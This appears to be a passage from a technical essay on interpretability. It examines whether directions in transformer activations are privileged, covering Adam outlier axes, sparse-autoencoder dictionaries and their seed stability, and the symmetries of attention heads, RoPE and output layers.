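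The outlier axes satisfy independence because training produced them, not an interpreter. Adam scaled each stored weight separately, and when Elhage and colleagues separated the basis of the weights from the basis of the stream, the outliers followed the basis of the weights. The evidence for these axes comes from the network's training and stored weights. Unlike the neurons of a typical tanh network, they can't be identified from the function the network computes, because a transformer and its rotated copy compute the same function with different axes in the stream.

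The claim that some coordinate is large for nearly every input is selective, since it is true of many models trained with Adam and false of the small model trained with SGD. But fixing the outlier axes leaves most of the basis free. If we fix 60 of them in a stream of 1,280 dimensions, the other 1,220 dimensions can still rotate among themselves, which leaves about 91% of the original freedom, measured by the number of independent angles. Adam also treats the remaining axes differently from their rotations, but this doesn't show that features lie along them. A claim that some direction in those 1,220 dimensions detects a pattern may still be trivial.

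Within one trained transformer, the same outlier coordinates are large across inputs and many layers. They disappear if we rotate the residual stream, which leaves the computation intact, or if we train with an optimizer that does not favour the coordinate axes. Changing the optimizer also changes the learned weights, so that result is evidence against treating outlier axes as part of how transformers in general represent language, but not against a claim about one particular network.

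Adam's extra sensitivity to coordinates adds no information about the text, so it does not make the axes relevant to what the network represents. The network may well need a large shared component, but that component does not need to lie on an axis. The axes would be irrelevant even if what a state represents depends on its history, as a heart's function arguably depends on what hearts were selected for. The optimizer is part of that history, but the part of training that could plausibly give a state its content is the correction of errors, and the loss that measures those errors is the same for every rotation of the residual stream.

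A basis like this is more than a naming convention, because we need the stored axes to explain why the trained weights have the values they do and why rounding harms the network so much. But it isn't natural in the sense that structural claims about computation require, because we can explain how the network uses its stream to predict the next word without mentioning the axes, by describing the large components as directions. For example, if someone finds that a coordinate raises the scores of common words, the finding is about a direction, and it remains true in a rotated copy of the network where that direction is no longer a coordinate.

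## Sparsity and learned feature dictionaries

A transformer's architecture favours no axes in the residual stream, and its computation doesn't depend on the ones that Adam favours. But the activation vectors may still distinguish some directions. A network's activation vectors on a large amount of text form a cloud of points. If most features are absent from most inputs, the points should gather along certain directions, and we might be able to find those directions from the shape of the cloud.

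### Two sources in a plane

Suppose a layer's state is $(s_1, s_2)$, the strengths of two features that vary independently. If both strengths are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density is proportional to

$$e^{-s_1^2/2}\,e^{-s_2^2/2} = e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data would reveal which two directions carried the features.

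Suppose instead that each feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has strength 1 or $-1$. Both features are absent in 81% of cases, exactly one is present in 18%, and both are present in 1%. So 18 out of 19 non-zero states lie on one of two lines, and a rotation visibly moves those lines.

We can detect the change with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The state $(1,0)$ has an L1 norm of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, with an L1 norm of 1.41, although its length is still 1. The L1 norm of $(1,1)$ falls from 2 to 1.41, but this state is rare. Over all non-zero states, the average L1 norm is 1.05 in the original coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones. We can find the two lines by looking for the rotation with the lowest average.

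This stops working when the features are present more than about 59% of the time, because the diagonals then have the lower average. If both features are always present, the cloud consists of the four corners of a square, $(\pm1, \pm1)$. Rotating by 45 degrees turns these into $(\pm1.41, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1.41)$, which have only one non-zero coordinate each. A method that looks for sparse coordinates will therefore return the diagonals, while one that looks for independent coordinates will return the original axes, because the diagonal coordinates are not independent (each is zero exactly when the other isn't). Both results describe the cloud correctly, and we can't determine from the cloud alone which of the two properties to care about.

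### Recovering independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent coordinates. It assumes that the data have the form $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are independent and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix whose columns are the feature directions. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which imposes independence only up to the second order, that is, on variances and covariances. Once we transform the data so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, every rotation keeps them that way, so variances and covariances can't identify which rotation gives the independent coordinates.

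If the sources are fully independent, the data can determine the mixing matrix $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns, which is about as much freedom as ReLU leaves in a hidden layer. *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) restates Comon's theorem that, under mild assumptions, a random vector and its linear image both have independent entries only if the linear map permutes and rescales the entries. The main assumption is that at most one source is Gaussian, since two Gaussian sources of equal variance stay independent when rotated, as in the example above. Sparsity isn't required, but a source that is usually zero is far from Gaussian.

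Features of text are rarely independent, since a passage that mentions Einstein is likely to mention science. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) shows that certain restrictions on higher-order moments can replace the independence assumption. A more basic problem is that an invertible $A$ allows only as many features as there are dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

A language model plausibly keeps track of far more properties of text than its stream has coordinates. In their toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues studied how this could work with a network that compresses $n$ feature strengths into $m < n$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

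$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

When features were usually present, the network gave orthogonal directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it used the same space to store four features, arranged in two antipodal (opposite-facing) pairs. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

One pair shows why this can be worthwhile. Take $W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ and $b = 0$, so that two features share a single number:

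| Features present | $x$ | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | $(1,0)$ | $1$ | $(1,0)$ |
| the other | $(0,1)$ | $-1$ | $(0,1)$ |
| both | $(1,1)$ | $0$ | $(0,0)$ |

When only one of the two features is present, it pushes the other's output below zero, and ReLU sets that output to zero. The network is therefore wrong only when both are present. If each is present 20% of the time, independently, both are present in 4% of cases. Dropping one of the features would cause an error whenever that feature is present, which is 20% of cases.

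*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits this model with equally important features. Up to $m$ represented features can all be orthogonal, but more than $m$ must overlap. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ measure the overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes them as small when the network has to compress little and substantial when it has to compress a lot.

Features in superposition can't form a basis, because there are more of them than dimensions. For example, if a plane has three feature directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, the state $(1,1)$ could be the sum of the first two or 1.41 times the third. A basis gives every state exactly one set of coordinates, but here we need a further rule to choose between descriptions, such as preferring the one that uses the fewest directions. A set of directions used in this way is called a dictionary.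 Sparsity might therefore privilege a dictionary even when the features can't form a basis.

### When the data determine the dictionary

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a uniqueness theorem for this case. Let $A$ be an $n \times m$ matrix whose columns are the true directions, and let every data point be $y = Aa$, where the code $a$ is $k$-sparse (has at most $k$ non-zero entries). The theorem requires different $k$-sparse codes to produce different data points, which, for $m \geq 2k$, means that any $2k$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent. It also requires enough data for each choice of $k$ columns; $k+1$ random points per choice are sufficient with probability one. Under these conditions, any dictionary of $m$ columns that reproduces all the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes has the same columns as $A$,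 up to order and scale.

The proof is easy for $k = 1$. Every data point lies on one of $m$ lines through the origin, and an alternative dictionary needs a column along each line, which uses up all its columns. For larger $k$, the data points that use the same $k$ columns fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. Any alternative dictionary must reproduce these subspaces, and their intersections determine the individual directions.

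Samples covering every choice of active columns are sufficient to recover the dictionary, but not necessary. With 16,384 columns and 64 active at a time, there are about $10^{180}$ choices, far too many to sample. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that on the order of $n \log n$ samples are enough when the dictionary is a basis of $n$ vectors and the codes are random in a suitable way.

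The condition on the columns matters more, because uniqueness can fail without it. If many feature directions lie in one plane, different pairs of directions can produce the same point, and the data may not determine which directions in the plane are the features. An antipodal pair violates the condition even for $k = 1$, since strength 1 along one direction gives the same point as strength $-1$ along the other. Requiring all strengths to be non-negative removes this ambiguity, but the theorem does not make that assumption.

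### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such dictionaries is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activation vectors of the network under study. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the original version, $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises

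$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise codes that are not sparse. The entries of $z$ are called latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Researchers usually fix these columns at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making $z$ smaller and the columns longer. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and set all but the $k$ largest latents to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Explained variance measures how well the reconstruction works, from 0 for always predicting the average to 1 for a perfect copy.

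An SAE is trained to find a sparse description of any data, and would return a dictionary even for isotropic Gaussian data. So finding a dictionary doesn't show that the network's own features are sparse. One way to test whether they are is to compare the data with a Gaussian control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for artificial data and word vectors in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. At the same explained variance, SAEs could describe data made from sparse features much more sparsely than Gaussian data. The gap was smaller for word vectors, which suggests that they have some sparse structure, but less than data built to have it.

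Even when the features are known to be sparse, an SAE may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on it with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common features. All four explained 71% of the variance.

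These failures are consistent with the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction and these SAEs fall well short of that. But they show that a fairly good reconstruction doesn't imply that the dictionary is close to the true one.

### Training the autoencoder again

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but we can train the SAE again and check whether it finds the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine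 similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents shared only 42% of them. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. The unshared latents were not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where the latent was active. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. The network may well represent such citations, but an analyst who trained only the other SAE might have missed this.

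Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported in an appendix that its training runs were robust to the seed. Earlier studies that found high overlap between seeds had used smaller SAEs with ReLU, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

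Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated for each latent how often a similar one reappears. They required only that some decoder vector in the other SAE have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's definition. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The averages hide a split, though, because most latents reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The split also depends on the kind of SAE:

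| SAE with 16,384 latents | Average active | Explained variance | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable dictionary also gave the worst reconstruction. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but reduced stability. This fits the uniqueness theorem, whose condition on the columns gets stricter as $k$ grows, though it could have other causes. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

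### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the spaces that the unstable latents span in different runs. The main directions of that space in one run captured nearly as much of the unstable latents in another run as that run's own main directions did. The space is large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the full activation space, so chance alone would produce considerable overlap. Still, the unstable latents in different runs seem to span a similar region of activation space, even though the individual latents differ.

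To test whether this could explain the instability, the researchers built an artificial dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of this dictionary, because 20 directions in a plane violate its condition on the columns. The same thing may happen in a real network, although the experiment doesn't show that every unstable latent has this origin.

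If it is right, sparsity can privilege individual directions in some cases and only a subspace, such as a plane, in others. The plane itself would not be arbitrary, but the choice of directions within it would be, like the choice of axes in the linear network.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the stable latents, those whose directions reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. An analyst who can train several SAEs therefore doesn't have to rely on the latents from a single seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead regularises the SAE's weights, aiming for stability within a single training run.

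### Changing the size of the dictionary

The analyst chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects what the latents represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a set that is unique and complete, and whose features can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

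Adding some latents from the larger SAE improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. Most of these latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. They captured information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding other latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. These latents worked only as replacements for existing ones. Sometimes several narrow latents replaced one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. In other cases, a single latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one.

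Leask and colleagues illustrate this merging with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for each object. A larger SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a blue square is their sum. The L1 norm of the activations is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a combined "blue square" latent. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the combined latent, even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

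The uniqueness theorem is of limited help here because it compares only dictionaries with the same $m$ and $k$. The coloured shapes have an exact description with $m = 6$ and $k = 2$ and another with $m = 9$ and $k = 1$. Even the six-latent description isn't unique if every object has exactly one colour and one shape, both at full strength. We could add any vector to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any object. The theorem excludes this case by requiring data for every pair of columns, including "blue" with "red".

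Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found usually don't fully account for a latent. The network may still have a real feature for Einstein that happens to lie near its features for scientists and Germany. The choice of dictionary size determines whether the analyst finds one latent for Einstein or separate latents for his attributes.

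### Random networks and random directions

A dictionary might also reflect the text more than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of these randomised models. A language model then described each latent and used the description to predict where the latent was active. In many settings, these predictions scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially for larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

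Even a random network can have sparse structure in its activations, partly because matrix multiplication preserves sparse structure in the input. If the input to a layer is $x = Dz$ with a sparse code $z$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The sparse code is the same, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$. Text has sparse structure to pass along because it is full of rare words.

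The latents did differ in what they responded to. In randomised models they mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, whereas in trained models they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore criticise the scores without claiming that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

Stability across seeds separates trained networks from random ones better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had convincing descriptions. This is a little surprising if random networks just pass on sparse structure. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents can't give each token its own latent, and SAEs trained with different seeds may end up with latents for different tokens.

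Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In three baselines for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report that these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the interpretability of latents (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts such as which country Paris is in (0.73 against 0.72).

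The SAEs whose directions could still move came closest to fully trained SAEs in reconstruction and editing, but their directions were not entirely random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Completely frozen directions did worse, with JumpReLU's explained variance at 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the trained version. But in one setting they predicted concepts as well as trained directions did, at 0.70. With over 73,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

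### Judging learned dictionaries

Sparsity partly satisfies independence. The network and the text it processes determine whether activation vectors gather along certain directions, and the rotation that removed the outlier coordinates does not change this. If we rotate the stream by $O$, each state $Aa$ becomes $(OA)a$, so the directions rotate with the stream and the sparse code $a$ stays the same. But the reported dictionary also depends on the researcher, who chooses its size, the sparsity penalty and whether to look for sparse coordinates or, say, independent ones. The coloured shapes example shows that these choices can determine whether "blue" is a feature.

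The theorems are highly selective, since under their conditions only the order and scale of the dictionary elements remain free. Actual dictionaries exclude much less. The claim that some latent responds to a given concept is nearly as easy to satisfy as the similar claim about neurons in a wide random layer, though it is more informative if it specifies in advance which direction should respond.

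About half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment pass a demanding test of stability across seeds, and a minority clearly fail it. Latents are less stable across dictionary sizes because they split and merge. Neither test retrains the language model, so the results can at most support claims about the one network whose activations the SAE describes.

Some evidence suggests that the stable latents are relevant. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the unstable latents were active only about 2.4 times less often. Later layers evidently use the information in the stable directions. But removing a "blue square" latent would also do damage in a network that handles colour and shape separately, so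 we can't determine from this test whether a latent is one of the network's own units.

Latents with similar directions in different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not have similar effects on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that researchers who match latents across seeds also compare how removing each one changes the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that pass this test rises between layers 6 and 11. It is still unknown whether both latents in a passing pair would also get the same description.

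## What architectural symmetries leave fixed in attention heads and output layers

ReLU, Adam and sparse activations each make some directions special by breaking a symmetry, so a rotation changes something about the network, its training or its activations. Structure can also be non-arbitrary because it stays the same under every symmetry the network has. For example, no point on a sphere is special, but the distance between two points stays the same however we turn the sphere. Similarly, the linear network's hidden layer had no special axes, but every rewritten version of the network had the same product $W_2W_1$.

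Philosophers of physics use this idea when they call a quantity "surplus structure" because it varies under a theory's symmetries. Newton's laws keep their form if we add the same constant velocity to every body in the universe. This changes absolute velocities but not relative ones, so most philosophers conclude that absolute velocity is surplus structure in Newton's theory. For a network, the principle means disregarding whatever we can change without changing what the network computes.

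### Queries and keys

An attention head compares two short vectors to decide how much one token draws on another. From the first token's stream vector $x$ it computes a query $q = W_Q x$, and from the other token's vector $y$ it computes a key $k = W_K y$. Their inner product is the score:

$$q^\top k = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y.$$

A function called softmax then turns all the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1.

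No nonlinearity acts on the query or the key before they meet, so we can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose $\Lambda^{-\top}$:

$$(\Lambda W_Q)^\top(\Lambda^{-\top}W_K) = W_Q^\top \Lambda^\top\Lambda^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Take a head with two-dimensional queries and keys, and let $\Lambda$ multiply the second coordinate of every query by 10:

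| | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| query | $(2,\ 1)$ | $(2,\ 10)$ |
| first key | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 0.1)$ |
| second key | $(1,\ -1)$ | $(1,\ -0.1)$ |
| scores | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| angle between the keys | 90° | 11° |

The two heads pay exactly the same attention to everything, so the angle between two keys tells us nothing about what the head computes.

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ doesn't change, and neither does anything we can calculate from it. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the head has 128, the product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128. The head's scores therefore depend on each token's state only through a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, which the product determines. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what the head copies, have the same freedom and also a fixed product. A claim that one head reads nothing from the subspace another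 head writes to is about subspaces that these products determine, and it could easily be false.

We can even get individual directions out of the product if we accept the lengths and angles of the residual stream. The singular value decomposition writes

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_i$. If the positive numbers $s_i$ all differ, each pair of directions is unique up to a shared sign, whatever coordinates the head uses internally. This doesn't make them features, since a head could just as well match features whose directions overlap, and the decomposition would still return perpendicular ones.

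*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that rules out further symmetries for a single attention layer without biases. Suppose two such layers give the same output for every sequence, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and we can turn one layer into the other by reordering the heads and changing coordinates inside each. Heads can't be mixed with one another, so what the layer computes fixes its division into heads, much as what a typical tanh layer computes fixes its division into neurons.

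### Measuring keys by what they do

Some methods depend on angles that the head's computation doesn't determine. KeyDiff, for example, saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys, chosen by the cosine similarity between keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two versions of a model that compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens. They object to explaining KeyDiff's success by geometry that the computation doesn't determine, but they don't dispute that the method works well in practice.

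They also propose a distance that doesn't have this problem:

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q^\top k_1 - q^\top k_2)^2\big],$$

where the average runs over the queries the head actually produces. This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. Suppose the queries in the original head above are $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, equally often. The first query gives the two keys scores of 3 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 3, so $d^2 = 4$. The rewritten head produces the same scores and therefore the same distance. So we can have a meaningful geometry inside a head, provided we take it from the way queries use keys. It does depend on the text, because different text produces different queries.

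### What rotary encoding adds

The scores above ignore word order. Many current language models add it with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. At position $t$ in the text, it rotates the $j$-th plane by the angle $t\theta_j$. The frequencies $\theta_j$ run from 1 radian per token down to tiny fractions of a radian. If $R(t)$ is the matrix that performs all these rotations, the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ is

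$$x^\top W_Q^\top R(s-t)\, W_K\, y,$$

which depends on how far apart the tokens are but not on where they are in the text.

A rotation now sits between the two matrices, and most choices of $\Lambda$ no longer cancel. Yao and colleagues derive the ones that do. Multiply $W_Q$ by $\Lambda$ and $W_K$ by $N$. To preserve every score, we need

$$\Lambda^\top R(\tau)\, N = R(\tau) \quad\text{for every distance } \tau.$$

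At $\tau = 0$ there is no rotation, so $\Lambda^\top N = I$ and $\Lambda^\top = N^{-1}$. Substituting this gives $R(\tau)N = N R(\tau)$, so $N$ must commute with all the rotations.

We can split $N$ into 2 by 2 blocks, where block $N_{jk}$ carries plane $k$ into plane $j$. For a distance of one token, the condition on each block is

$$R_{\theta_j} N_{jk} = N_{jk} R_{\theta_k},$$

where $R_\theta$ rotates a plane by $\theta$. First take two different planes with different frequencies. If $N_{jk}$ had an inverse, $R_{\theta_j}$ and $R_{\theta_k}$ would be the same map in different coordinates. They would then have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), but the traces are $2\cos\theta_j$ and $2\cos\theta_k$, which differ for the frequencies RoPE uses. If $N_{jk}$ instead sent exactly one line to zero, $R_{\theta_k}$ would have to map that line to itself, and a rotation by such an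 angle moves every line. The only remaining possibility is $N_{jk} = 0$, so the planes can't mix.

Within one plane, $N_{jj}$ must commute with a rotation. Writing out the entries shows that it must have the form

$$N_{jj} = \begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates the plane and scales it by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 planes and two free numbers for each, so 128 adjustable numbers remain of the 16,384 in an arbitrary matrix.

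*Power law graph attention* (2026) calls the underlying algebra classical. Tran and colleagues add a proof that, under assumptions similar to the earlier theorem's, the only other symmetries of RoPE attention are reordering the heads and the usual freedom in $W_V$ and $W_O$. The result requires the planes to have distinct frequencies, because planes with the same frequency could mix with one another.

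RoPE gives an attention head privileged planes, but no privileged axes within them. The planes can't be swapped, as neurons can, because each rotates at its own speed. The fastest completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest in a 128-dimensional head takes about 54,000. The value of a head's fifth coordinate is still arbitrary, because we can rotate that coordinate into its partner without changing the attention scores. Any such change rotates the query and key by the same angle within a plane, and if it lengthens one, it shortens the other in proportion. Each score is a sum with one term per plane, and these changes leave every term fixed. Whether a head attends mainly through its fast or slow planes therefore doesn't depend on which equivalent weights we use.

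Each plane in a RoPE head can be rescaled separately, so angles between whole keys remain arbitrary. The change in the table above would alter the head's scores because it stretches only one of a plane's two coordinates. Stretching both query coordinates by the same factor, and shrinking the key coordinates to match, would leave the scores unchanged. So would scaling all of a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), this rescaling can change which heads have the largest gradients, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may not describe the function at all.

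*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom inside heads to make models easier to quantize. It applies rotations between $W_V$ and $W_O$, where the freedom is larger, and leaves queries and keys alone because the planar rotations available there offer too few parameters. Tran and colleagues found signs of the same freedom in separately trained layers. They reinitialised the first attention layer of small six-layer transformers and retrained only that layer from different seeds. Interpolating between the weights of two retrained layers raised the loss. Matching up the heads still left 62–91% of this increase. When they also aligned the coordinates inside each head, only about a tenth remained. Much of the apparent difference between these layers was therefore a difference in coordinates, although the rest of each network was identical, which made agreement easier.

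### What next-token probabilities determine

A language model's last step has the same form as an attention score. The model turns a text $x$ into a final state $f(x)$, has an output vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$, and assigns the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}.$$

Multiplying all the final states by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the output vectors by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the converse: if two models assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, then a single linear map connects their final states, however different the networks are.

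The proof takes only a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y_A \mid x)}{p(y_B \mid x)} = \big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x).$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be as well. If the final state has $M$ dimensions, we choose $M$ pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of a matrix, $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$ for every text $x$, and if $L'$ has an inverse,

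$$f'(x) = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^\top f(x).$$

The proof requires the output vectors to vary enough that $L$ and $L'$ are invertible. This is called the diversity condition, and it takes at least $M+1$ tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet. An image classifier with ten labels and a final layer of 512 neurons can't meet it.

Linear maps preserve straight lines, planes and parallel directions, but not lengths, angles or axes. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model's final states, the steps are also parallel in every other model with the same probabilities, provided the diversity condition holds. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that lack diversity or have different widths. For these models, only the part of each final state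 that affects the probabilities is fixed up to a linear map. For example, if all differences between output vectors lie in a plane of a three-dimensional space, the states can vary in any way along the third dimension, so states that form a parallelogram in one model may not form one in another. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, properties defined through the model's predictions hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none.

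No two trained models assign exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the difference in log probability and gives likely tokens the most weight. They construct a model whose final states lie nearest the output vectors of the tokens it predicts, and a second model with these vectors and their states rearranged. As the output vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same token for each text, and the divergence falls towards zero. But the final states stay in place, and no linear map takes one model's states to the other's. The geometry also depends on the ratios between the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which barely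 affect the divergence. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, some classifiers that performed similarly well had quite different representations.

A stricter measure of closeness restores the connection. Nielsen and colleagues define one from the variation in log probabilities, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Both results concern only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that the states of earlier layers are nearly determined up to rigid motions, which preserve distances, if the rest of the network doesn't stretch or compress distances too much. None of these results singles out axes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) does, but only under conditions beyond those needed to recover a classifier's underlying variables up to linear mixing.

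### Which angles mean something

Since $f(x)$ transforms by $A$ and $g(y)$ by $A^{-\top}$, they are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction between a direction we add to a state to change the model's behaviour and a direction we use to measure a state. They prove that the vector space alone doesn't supply the inner product needed to compare the two by the angle between them.

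Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to choose it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They call two concepts causally separable if we can vary them independently, as we can vary the gender of a word and whether it is English or French. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. Under an assumption about how the concepts vary across the vocabulary, they arrive at

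$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\, v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are differences between output vectors, such as the one from "king" to "queen", and $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary.

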